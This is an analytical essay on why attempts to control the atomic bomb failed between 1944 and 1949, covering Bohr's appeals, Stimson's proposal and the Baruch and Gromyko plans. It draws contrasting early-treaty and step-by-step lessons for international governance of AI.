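# Early Treaty or Step by Step: Opposite Lessons for AI from the Failure to Control the Atomic Bomb, 1944–1949

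## Two opposite lessons from the failure to control the bomb

In the 1940s, "international control of atomic energy" meant placing atomic materials, plants and weapons under an international body or binding international rules. Scientists began to press for it in 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb. Governments negotiated over it at the United Nations in 1946 but did not reach an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

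The schemes varied widely in ambition. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American science during the Second World War, proposed that countries exchange scientific information freely and admit international inspectors. In March 1946 an American committee went much further, proposing that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. The Soviet proposal of June 1946 would have banned atomic weapons and required their owners to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect.

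People who write about artificial intelligence often return to the failure to control the atomic bomb between 1944 and 1949, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call it a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the country that held the monopoly considered giving it up. On the early-treaty reading, those years were a lost chance, so a treaty on a dangerous technology must come before the capability exists or spreads. The Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis expresses the worry behind this reading in Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), asking, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" On the step-by-step reading, sweeping early schemes fail, and workable limits come piecemeal, after rivals have experienced a shared danger.

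### Chronology, 1944–1949

Most of these dates come from Zaidi and Dafoe and from the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

- May 1944: The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urges Winston Churchill to open talks with the Soviet Union about the bomb.
- August 1944: Bohr makes the same case to Franklin Roosevelt.
- September 1944: Bush and Conant advise that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years.
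- July 1945: The United States explodes the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- 21 September 1945: Henry Stimson, the departing Secretary of War, puts a proposal for international control to President Truman's cabinet.
- 15 November 1945: The United States, Britain and Canada issue a joint declaration on atomic energy.
- December 1945: At a conference in Moscow, the Soviet Union agrees to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.
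- 24 January 1946: The UN General Assembly creates the commission.
- March 1946: A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completes the most detailed of the American plans.
- 14 June 1946: The financier Bernard Baruch presents an altered version, the Baruch Plan, to the commission.
- 19 June 1946: The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answers with a proposal to ban the weapons first.
- 1 and 25 July 1946: The United States tests two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.
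- Late December 1946: Soviet scientists achieve their first chain reaction, in an experimental reactor.
- 31 December 1946: Ten members of the commission vote for the American plan; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain, in effect a veto.
- 1947–1948: Delegates keep up a token debate over a plan that was dead by early 1947.
- 1949: The commission's work comes to an end.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union explodes its first atomic bomb, near Semipalatinsk.

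The American monopoly lasted four years, and hardly anyone in Washington expected it to be so short. General Leslie Groves, director of the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), claimed in May 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. Officials who believed him had little reason to hurry into a treaty. Bush and Conant had given a much more accurate estimate eight months earlier.

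### The two arguments, premise by premise

The early-treaty reading, set out as an argument, runs like this:

1. At some point between 1944 and 1946, the Soviet Union would have accepted and kept a deal that the United States could have offered.
2. Delay destroyed that chance, or greatly reduced it, and the price was an arms race.
3. AI stands at a comparable point today: the most dangerous capability does not exist yet, or has not spread.
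4. So governments should agree on a treaty now, before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

The claim that a deal was possible can be fairly modest. If an arms race is bad enough, a one-in-ten chance of avoiding it was worth a serious attempt. But so modest a claim supports trying early without giving much reason to expect success. The argument also requires that a deal was possible at first and later became impossible. Nobody lost anything by waiting if Stalin would have signed as readily in 1948 as in 1944, or if he would never have signed. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, which could mark the point when a deal became impossible. But they also report that historians think he was unlikely to have agreed to any form of international control.

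The step-by-step reading has its own chain:

1. Given the governments of the day and what each wanted, the failure of 1944–1949 was close to inevitable.
2. The arms agreements of 1963 and after grew out of a danger that both sides had come to share.
3. AI will allow time for the same kind of learning. Rival governments will meet a warning event, an accident or crisis that makes the danger plain and that they survive, while they can still act on it.
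4. So governments should take limited agreements as they become possible, and should not stake everything on one comprehensive treaty.

Zaidi and Dafoe offer the best support for the view that the early failure was nearly inevitable. They judge it "overdetermined" because there were several obstacles, and removing one would have left the others in place. Two of these obstacles recur in almost every later negotiation. The first is the order of the stages in which the parties disclose, hand over and disarm, since whoever moves early risks the other side stopping halfway. The second is the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection open enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack or espionage. American officials wanted to know what the Soviet Union was building, and the Soviet leadership regarded foreigners with that much access as a threat in themselves.

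The claim about the later agreements also rests on a counterfactual, that they would not have come without the shared danger. Summerscales provides a rival explanation, tracing the end of the long deadlock over inspection to satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling. Diplomats call such tools national technical means because a state can use them to monitor another from outside, without its permission. If these tools were the main reason for the agreements, the sensible advice would be to build monitoring tools without waiting for a scare.

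Both arguments draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, which is riskier than it looks. States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI and much of the science is public. A bomb needs uranium, which officials in 1946 believed to be rare enough to control. People who propose AI treaties often want to limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. By 1946 the world had also seen two cities destroyed, but a treaty on superintelligence would have to win support without any such demonstration. These differences, most of which Zaidi and Dafoe list themselves, are a problem for the early-treaty reading.

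Another difference Zaidi and Dafoe identify between nuclear weapons and AI is a more serious problem for the step-by-step reading. The value of more nuclear weapons levels off once a state can strike back after an attack. When both rivals can do this, they are mutually vulnerable. Each can destroy the other even after being struck first, and neither gains much by racing further. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. Without one, rivals might keep racing during the period when the step-by-step approach expects them to be learning.

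The two readings directly contradict each other only on whether an early deal was possible. Someone could believe that controlling the bomb was hopeless in the 1940s and still want an AI treaty first, because they expect no second chance with AI.

### Three meanings of "before"

Both camps talk about agreements made "before" a dangerous technology arrives, and the word covers at least three different situations.

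| Meaning of "before" | When it held for the atomic bomb | Proposals from that period | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has the capability | Until July 1945 | Bohr's appeals; the Bush–Conant memorandum | No one has built superintelligence |
| Before a rival has it | July 1945 to August 1949 | Stimson's proposal; the Baruch Plan | One country has it alone |
| Before its owners deploy it in numbers | Until roughly the end of the 1940s | Stimson's proposal; the Baruch Plan | It exists but few organisations use it |

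The last of the three periods ended gradually. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

By the time Baruch spoke in June 1946, the United States had exploded three atomic bombs, two of them over cities, and it exploded a fourth seventeen days later. The Baruch Plan therefore came after the capability existed, but before a rival had the bomb and before anyone had many of them. A preventive ban is an agreement forbidding a weapon before anyone has built or deployed it. The plan's failure is poor evidence that such a ban must fail when nobody has the weapon at all. For the same reason, advocates of a preventive ban on superintelligence cannot cite the plan as an example of one that nearly succeeded.

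The bargaining also changes once one side has the weapon. Before then, no government has to give one up, but nobody can point to the damage it does, and it is hard to write rules for plants that do not exist. Bohr's memorandum of July 1944 contained nothing specific on stages, verification or the disposal of weapons and facilities. Once one side has a monopoly, the danger is obvious, but stages are hardest to agree on because one party must surrender a weapon in exchange for the other's promise not to make one.

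### How to judge what might have happened

Anyone who explains why control of the bomb failed is making a counterfactual claim, which is a claim about what would have happened had some past event gone differently. Many historians reject such claims, and E. H. Carr dismissed them as parlour games. Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that, outside the laboratory, an analyst who thinks that C caused E can only compare real cases with and without C or imagine the same case without C. Comparing real cases requires more cases than causes. What statisticians call the degrees of freedom is the number of cases, minus the number of proposed causes, minus one, so a single case with a single proposed cause has 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The attempt to control the bomb is a single case with a dozen proposed causes.

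Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out the standard rules for such claims in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), and Levy revised them in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015). Three of these rules matter most here.

A counterfactual should change as little of history as possible. Imagining a missed shot, a different result in a close election or a leader's death leaves most of the world as it was. Imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a much larger change, because whatever produced it would have altered many other things. A different decision can count as a small change if the leader came close to making it. Levy adds that it does not count if leaders passed over the option because they thought its disadvantages outweighed its advantages, since the historian must then change their beliefs as well.

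The change a counterfactual supposes should be consistent with everything else in the story, a requirement philosophers call cotenability. Fearon argues that a critic has to show that the change would have brought other changes with it, and that these would have led to a different outcome from the one claimed. He does not count it as an objection that the change could never have happened.

A counterfactual argument should trace each link from the change to the outcome, using what is known about the people involved and generalisations that have support elsewhere. Long chains are weak even when each link is likely. Five steps, each 80 percent likely given the one before, yield the final result only about 33 percent of the time. The original outcome may also happen by another route. If one trigger for a war fails to appear, another may turn up the following month.

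The rules can be applied to the question of whether the United States would still have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had won the 2000 presidential election. The change is tiny, a matter of some disputed ballots in Florida. But to be consistent, the story must also include the different advisers and relations with Congress that a President Gore would have had. The political scientist Frank Harvey traced the links through Gore's own beliefs, his likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence, public opinion and Saddam Hussein's probable behaviour, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war as well. Other scholars dispute this, and many people think it obvious that there would have been no invasion. Levy uses the case to distinguish between how easily the change could have happened and how much would have followed from it, since the two questions are easy to confuse.

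Even careful use of the rules leaves room for bias. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that "each school of thought can foster its own favorite set of supporting counterfactuals." Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, is less troubled and proposes that scholars map the range of histories each theory allows instead of looking for the single true one. This only partly helps a government deciding whether to seek a treaty, because it still has to act on some estimate of the odds. Bias can also lead to fatalism. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how likely that outcome was beforehand, and Levy notes that they sometimes come to see an outcome as overdetermined even though it had once looked highly improbable. This is a reason to discount somewhat any verdict that international control never had a chance.

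Zaidi and Dafoe list several "distant counterfactuals" under which control might have succeeded, including a Soviet Union content with junior status and two superpowers of equal strength. Under the rules, equal strength would have required a different world. But one route they mention to a more accommodating Soviet Union is Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, and the death of one man of 66 is a small change, though it is unclear what his successors would have done. A different answer from Roosevelt to Bohr in 1944 would also have been a small change, if Roosevelt was anywhere near giving it. Avoiding an arms race would still have required many further steps, most of which depended on Moscow.

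## Approaching Stalin early: Bohr in 1944 and Stimson in 1945

Niels Bohr learned of the Anglo-American bomb project in the autumn of 1943, after he escaped from occupied Denmark and the British flew him to England. He spent much of the next two years trying to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before anyone used it. Because he proposed this before anyone had a bomb, it is the closest example from the 1940s of what advocates of an early treaty recommend.

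### Bohr's argument

Bohr's (1950) *Open Letter to the United Nations* quotes at length from the memoranda he wrote in July 1944 and March 1945. He argued that the American lead could only be temporary, because any large industrial country would eventually be able to build a bomb. The project had turned out smaller than he might have expected, and researchers kept finding easier ways to produce the explosive material. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, recalled in a 1964 talk, reproduced in Meade's (2023) *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that Bohr also expected the wartime alliance to break up once the war ended. The likely result was an arms race between hostile powers.

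To prevent a secret arms race, governments would have to open their laboratories, factories and military preparations to one another. Bohr knew they would normally refuse, but he thought they might agree if they gained security in return and the request came early enough. While the bomb was unfinished, the Americans and British could raise the matter as "friendly advice" to an ally. If they waited until preparations were far advanced, the same proposal would look like coercion, and no great nation would accept it.

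As a small first step, Bohr wanted the Western allies to ask Moscow how it would respond if physics that everyone already knew in outline led to something that required exceptional measures. Scientists who had known one another before the war could make the first contact without committing their governments, and nobody would have to hand over a design. Bohr argued that governments could judge each other's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede. He wrote that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once the partners had thought about the consequences of refusing, a confidence that rested more on the shared danger than on anything he knew about Stalin.

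### Why Roosevelt and Churchill said no

Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and an old friend of Roosevelt's, took Bohr's ideas to the president early in 1944. According to Bernstein's *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (1975), Frankfurter reported that the problem worried Roosevelt "to death" and that the president wanted London to know he was eager to explore safeguards. Churchill was far less receptive. His meeting with Bohr in May went so badly that Bohr could hardly speak. Bohr met Roosevelt on 26 August and left believing he had changed American policy.

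About three weeks later Churchill visited Roosevelt at his home in Hyde Park, New York, where the two men initialled a short record of their decisions, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). They rejected the suggestion that they inform the world about the bomb with a view to an international agreement, and agreed that Britain and the United States would go on collaborating after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

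As Oppenheimer pointed out, Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin. He had never proposed informing the world. Vannevar Bush misunderstood him even more badly. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records his belief that Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and have the Americans and British control it after the war. This was close to the opposite of Bohr's view, and it might suggest that a clearer messenger could have succeeded.

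Bernstein's evidence, however, suggests that Roosevelt never seriously considered Bohr's programme. In December 1942 Roosevelt had restricted the exchange of research with Britain, partly because he wrongly thought a treaty obliged the British to pass American secrets to Moscow. In August 1943 he and Churchill agreed not to give information about the bomb to anyone else without each other's consent. In June 1944, between his talks with Frankfurter and his meeting with Bohr, he signed an agreement to seek joint control of uranium and thorium ores. He never expressed interest in Bohr's programme to any of his associates. Bernstein concludes that his warm words to Bohr and Frankfurter were probably "genial deception", a habit of his. Martin Sherwin, another historian of the bomb, likewise observed that Roosevelt did nothing to remove the danger that supposedly worried him to death.

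James MacGregor Burns and Margaret Gowing instead think that Roosevelt was sincere in the summer and changed his mind at Hyde Park. There is also some evidence that he had not settled the question when he died. In March 1945 he told the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, that the time had come to tell the Soviets how far the research had gone. A few days later he acknowledged to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that he would have to choose between secrecy and international control. Bernstein allows that Roosevelt might eventually have offered Moscow shared control in return for political concessions, perhaps in Eastern Europe. Such an offer would have differed from Bohr's approach and come very close to the coercion he had warned against.

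Roosevelt also knew that the secret was leaking, since Stimson had told him in September 1943 that spies were already sending vital information to Russia. Bernstein suspects that the two men still avoided formally telling the Soviets because doing so would have invited questions and then demands to take part. As long as the project was officially secret, the Soviets could not raise the subject without admitting to espionage.

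### Advice from inside the project

Bush disagreed with Roosevelt's policy even though he had misunderstood Bohr. He feared that an Anglo-American monopoly would drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts to build its own bomb. At Stimson's urging, he and James Conant wrote their memorandum of 30 September 1944. They proposed giving international inspectors access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world, while letting countries keep manufacturing and military details secret. But neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt, according to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

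Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a related case in June 1945, a month before the first test. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. They doubted that Washington could monopolize the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large deposits. They also argued that a bigger arsenal would not bring safety, because a frightened rival might strike first. They believed that only a lack of trust stood in the way of an agreement, so how the world first learned of the bomb mattered a great deal. They recommended demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations.

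They had a second argument, for readers who thought international control was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, it would start in earnest no later than the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated. The United States should therefore delay the demonstration and leave its rivals unsure whether the bomb worked. This argument does not depend on Soviet goodwill, and events in Moscow that August gave it a good deal of support.

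Officials in Washington instead expected the use of the bomb against Japan to impress the Soviet Union and make it easier to deal with. Still, on 21 June the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientists advising on atomic policy, recommended that Truman tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it. The committee added that he might propose later talks on making the weapon "an aid to peace". But at the Potsdam conference on 24 July, eight days after the Trinity test, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned only a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say that it was atomic or propose talks.

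### Stimson's offer and the cabinet

Stimson had helped to discourage a fuller disclosure. At Potsdam he advised Truman that no system of control could work if it relied on a police state. By 11 September he had changed his mind. Stimson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that demanding internal reform of the Soviet Union would only cause resentment in Moscow. He warned that if the United States kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet suspicion would grow and the Soviet Union would race to build its own bomb. He cared less about whether that took four years or twenty than about whether the Soviets would be willing partners once they had it.

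Stimson proposed that the United States, after consulting Britain, take an offer directly to Moscow. The Americans would stop improving and manufacturing bombs if the British and Soviets agreed to do the same. They would impound their existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one without the consent of the other two. The three might also share the benefits of atomic energy for industry. Stimson thought it essential that the proposal come from the United States alone, because the Soviets would not take a debate among many small nations seriously. He admitted that his plan gambled on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner.

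Truman's cabinet discussed Stimson's proposal on 21 September, the day he left office. The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) show more support than the outcome would suggest. Six of those present agreed with Stimson outright, among them Dean Acheson and Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor. Three opposed him, and three wanted to wait, one of them for six months. But much of the discussion was about a different question, whether to give away the secret of the bomb. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, said the country might as well share all its military gadgets. Truman had to point out they were considering exchanging scientific knowledge, not industrial methods.

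The public heard an even less accurate version. The next day the *New York Times* reported that Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, had proposed revealing the secret to Russia, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret*. Patterson tried to correct the misunderstanding in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, noting that Stimson had never recommended revealing how to make the weapons.

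With Stimson gone, James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had the most influence on the question. He had begged Stimson not to recommend international talks. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record Byrnes's view on 10 October that the United States must first see whether it could "work out a decent peace". James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, asked whether they meant to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper". When Washington acted in November, it chose the United Nations, the kind of forum Stimson had advised against. At the Moscow conference in December, Soviet officials put atomic energy last on a long agenda. Byrnes had feared that they would ask him how to make a bomb, but according to Oppenheimer they showed little interest in discussing it.

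### What Moscow knew

Soviet intelligence had been following the project for years. In October 1941 a spy in London passed on the report of the MAUD Committee, the British scientists who had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet leadership did not act on it at first. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later supplied a sketch of the American bomb and details of implosion, which sets off the bomb by squeezing the nuclear material with conventional explosives.

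Even so, the Soviet project was still small in the spring of 1945. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the first full account of it, estimates in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that it employed about a thousand people or fewer. In May its leaders asked for just 400 more staff for the main laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the project into a crash programme under a special committee, and in January 1946 he told its scientific director to spare no expense. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining or looking for uranium. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Holloway thinks espionage saved time but Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without it by 1951 or 1952.

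These facts partly support Bohr's case, because in 1944 the Soviet Union had no crash programme to stop and Stalin had not yet grasped how much the bomb would matter. But they also suggest a danger that Bohr does not seem to have considered. An official American approach might have convinced Stalin that his spies' reports were genuine and led him to start the crash programme a year earlier.

### Would an early approach have worked?

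As time passed, an American president became more likely to approach Stalin, but an approach became less likely to prevent the arms race. If Bernstein is right, Roosevelt was not close to approaching Stalin in 1944. He had heard the case for doing so and preferred to keep the Soviets out, so imagining a different answer means changing his beliefs as well as his actions. A fuller conversation at Potsdam is easier to imagine, because Truman's own advisers had recommended it. It is easier still to imagine Truman making the offer Stimson proposed, given how much of the cabinet supported it. But by September 1945 the bomb had destroyed two cities and Stalin had ordered his crash programme.

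If a president had made the offer, it might well have reduced distrust somewhat, and Holloway's account gives some support for this. Stalin expected the Americans to use their monopoly to shape the peace, and he took a hard line to show that they could not intimidate him. Holloway thinks this made cooperation break down sooner than Stalin may have foreseen. An early private approach without threats could have slowed the breakdown. It would also have removed one grievance, that Stalin had to learn from spies what his allies were building. But the Soviet government suspected its own spies of feeding it disinformation, so it would have had trouble believing a friendly offer from Washington.

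Even with less distrust, an early approach could have worked only if Stalin had been willing to do without a bomb, and this is the weakest part of the case for it. Holloway concludes that "Even if Stalin had been informed, he would still have wanted a bomb." Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger, and the obvious remedy was a Soviet bomb. Bohr wanted to go beyond informing Stalin and offer him a share in a system of control. But Bohr did not ask the Americans to stop building the bomb during the war, and Stimson would have left the existing bombs in the United States. Under either plan Stalin would have had to hold back, at least at first, while another country had the weapon. Holloway is inferring Stalin's response to an offer he never received, so some doubt remains. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr and wished that Washington had listened to him, knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour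 that gave "any shred of hope".

The record therefore supports the claim that an early approach might have made the first years of the Cold War less hostile, but the early-treaty reading depends on the much stronger claim that such an approach could have led to a treaty Stalin would keep.

Any such treaty would also have needed inspection. Bohr thought this was technically manageable, because producing the explosive material required distinctive plants that inspectors could supervise if governments admitted them. Byrnes doubted that the Soviet government would admit them. According to State Department records, he told colleagues on 23 October 1945 that American representatives could barely move around Romania and Bulgaria, and that conditions in the Soviet Union were considerably worse. Stimson had not mentioned inspection in his memorandum to Truman.

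## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and whether it could have succeeded

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to study the safeguards that the United States would need before it shared control of atomic energy. The committee handed the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its only physicist. The consultants at first expected only to list the options and their weaknesses, but after seven weeks of touring the bomb plants and questioning experts, they agreed on a single plan.

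### Why the consultants would not rely on inspection

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained why they had dropped their first idea, a treaty under which every country could build its own atomic industry if it promised not to make bombs and admitted inspectors to verify this. Uranium goes through much the same mining, refining and processing whether it will end up in a power station or a bomb. A country could therefore do most of the work for a bomb without breaking the treaty, and inspectors would have to judge what it intended.

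Inspection would also take many people. One estimate was 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium from the common form. They would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists worked. They could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, so they would need to know as much as the best weapons designers, who were unlikely to want such dreary work. Even countries that had signed in good faith would be tempted to cheat, because each would see its rivals running plants that could make bomb material and would want a secret reserve of its own.

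The consultants proposed taking all the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, which can yield explosive material once there is uranium to start the reaction. It would run the mines, the refineries and every plant that made fissionable material, which is used in bombs and reactors. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still operate research reactors and some power plants under licence.

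Inspection would be much easier if only the Authority could mine uranium, because a mine run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden mines and plants, but the consultants thought that a whole secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too big to hide.

Any country that hosted one of the Authority's plants might seize it. The consultants wanted to spread the plants around the world so that no country could gain much of an advantage this way. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports their estimate that a country that seized plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. In that time other countries could go to war against it with conventional weapons. Lilienthal granted that the plan was only a warning device, but argued that absolute security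 was unattainable.

Some of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" fuel so that it could run a reactor but could not be used in a bomb without a difficult and conspicuous effort. No such process existed, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that none is possible. Prospectors later found uranium where nobody in 1946 had expected it, which would have made the mines harder to control. Even if every government had accepted the Authority, it would have had to rewrite some of its rules within a few years.

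### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American position at the United Nations largely because Congress trusted him. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had given a written assurance that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune in finance and did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He picked bankers and a mining engineer as his closest colleagues. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to stay on under him.

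Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the Baruch Plan revolutionary, but the plan's most radical idea, international ownership, came from the consultants, and Baruch weakened it. Mining executives had told him that international management of mines would be unworkable, and his team disliked the intrusion on private enterprise. He therefore proposed giving the Authority "dominion" over raw materials, a vague word that allowed mines to stay in national or private hands under supervision.

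Baruch's main addition was punishment for violators, which he demanded be "immediate, swift, and sure" in his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a punishment, but Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the atomic agreement. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

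Acheson's committee and the consultants all opposed Baruch's demand to remove the veto over penalties. If a great power broke the treaty, the only penalty that mattered would be war, and a UN voting rule would not determine whether countries went to war. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same point publicly in September 1946, arguing that once a country had violated the treaty, the others would be free to act as they liked. The demand also reversed the American position of 1945, when diplomats were drafting the UN Charter and Washington wanted a veto because it would not let other countries send American troops to war.

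The Soviet Union could count on few votes at the United Nations, so the veto was its main protection there. Baruch staked much of the negotiation on a clause limiting the veto, which added little to American security and which Soviet diplomats could attack as a breach of the postwar settlement. He also praised the clause so highly at home that he could hardly give it up.

The table compares the consultants' plan with the proposals that Baruch and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented in June.

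| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns and runs them | Under the Authority's "dominion"; others may run them | No international ownership |
| First step | World survey of raw materials | An early survey of raw materials | Ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| End of the American arsenal | At a late stage, with no date | Once control is working and punishments are in place | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
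| Response to a violation | Warning, then whatever other countries decide | Punishment without a veto | Punishment under national law; the veto stays |

### Who would go first

The consultants had wanted to say little about the order in which countries would disclose their secrets and hand over their plants. They feared that a section on stages would imply distrust of the Soviet Union before talks had begun. Acheson's committee insisted on at least a general discussion. General Groves, a member, wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Acheson and Vannevar Bush thought the details would have to wait for the negotiations. Bush wanted stages because the United States had sent most of its army home while the Soviet Union had kept large forces, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave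 the Americans the weaker side.

The resulting sequence began with a survey of uranium and thorium. The Authority would then take over mines, later production plants and finally work on explosives, and it would learn how to build a bomb only at that last stage. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed for negotiation could save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. Meanwhile the United States could go on making bombs. The committee deliberately left open when it would stop, and Baruch was no more specific. Truman wrote to him in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

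This order was bad for the Soviet Union. Wallace observed that Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what it wanted from the survey and then abandon the process with little loss. They direct the criticism at Baruch, but the survey was already the first step in the consultants' plan, so a friendlier negotiator who presented that plan unchanged would have met the same objection.

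On 19 June, Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) reversed the order by proposing that countries ban atomic weapons before agreeing on how to enforce the ban. They would destroy their stocks and pass laws to punish violators, and a committee would study how to check compliance. Wu notes that even the Soviet side recognised that nothing guaranteed a second agreement, on control, once the first had disposed of the American bombs.

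Other delegates doubted that a bare promise would last. *Soviet's Proposal* (Papers Past) reports that Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands listed earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. Gromyko replied at the end of July that people had misread him. *Atomic Energy Control* (N.Z. Press Association) reports that he said the Security Council could also impose sanctions. But he added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

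The talks then made little progress. In October 1946 the commission's scientists reported that they found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible, but this did not resolve the political dispute. The following year delegates could not agree on what it meant to "destroy" a bomb. Taking the mechanism apart leaves the nuclear fuel, which can be used in another bomb, so the Americans wanted to settle control of the fuel. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destruction.

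In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with two abstentions, for a report based largely on the American proposals. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so its vote could not put the proposals into effect. Baruch and his team then resigned. When the commission adopted a more detailed report in September 1947, the Soviet Union voted against it.

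### What Stalin and Molotov told each other

Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. There is less evidence about the Soviet side, but David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, discusses some of Stalin's correspondence with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that has come out of a Moscow archive.

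On 12 October 1946, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist and scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Lavrentiy Beria. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. He did not admire the American plan either, and he thought that any international control body would probably be American in practice.

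Soviet policy changed soon afterwards. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a device to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with their own, "and perhaps something else". The Americans replied that his proposals did not mention control. On 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin to suggest adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that Molotov keep this separate from the temporary inspection of conventional arms reductions.

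These cables are limited evidence that Stalin was coming round to inspection. He did accept in private that control of atomic energy should be permanent, which he had no need to do if he cared only about a speech. But Molotov offered the change as an answer to American criticism, and he placed the inspectors under a council in which Moscow had a veto. In 1947 Soviet delegates said they would accept periodic inspections of declared plants, but they offered almost nothing on how to find hidden ones. Moscow had not changed its order of steps by November 1948 either. In a directive that month, summarised in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, it told the delegation that quotas on atomic production were useless without a ban on the weapons.

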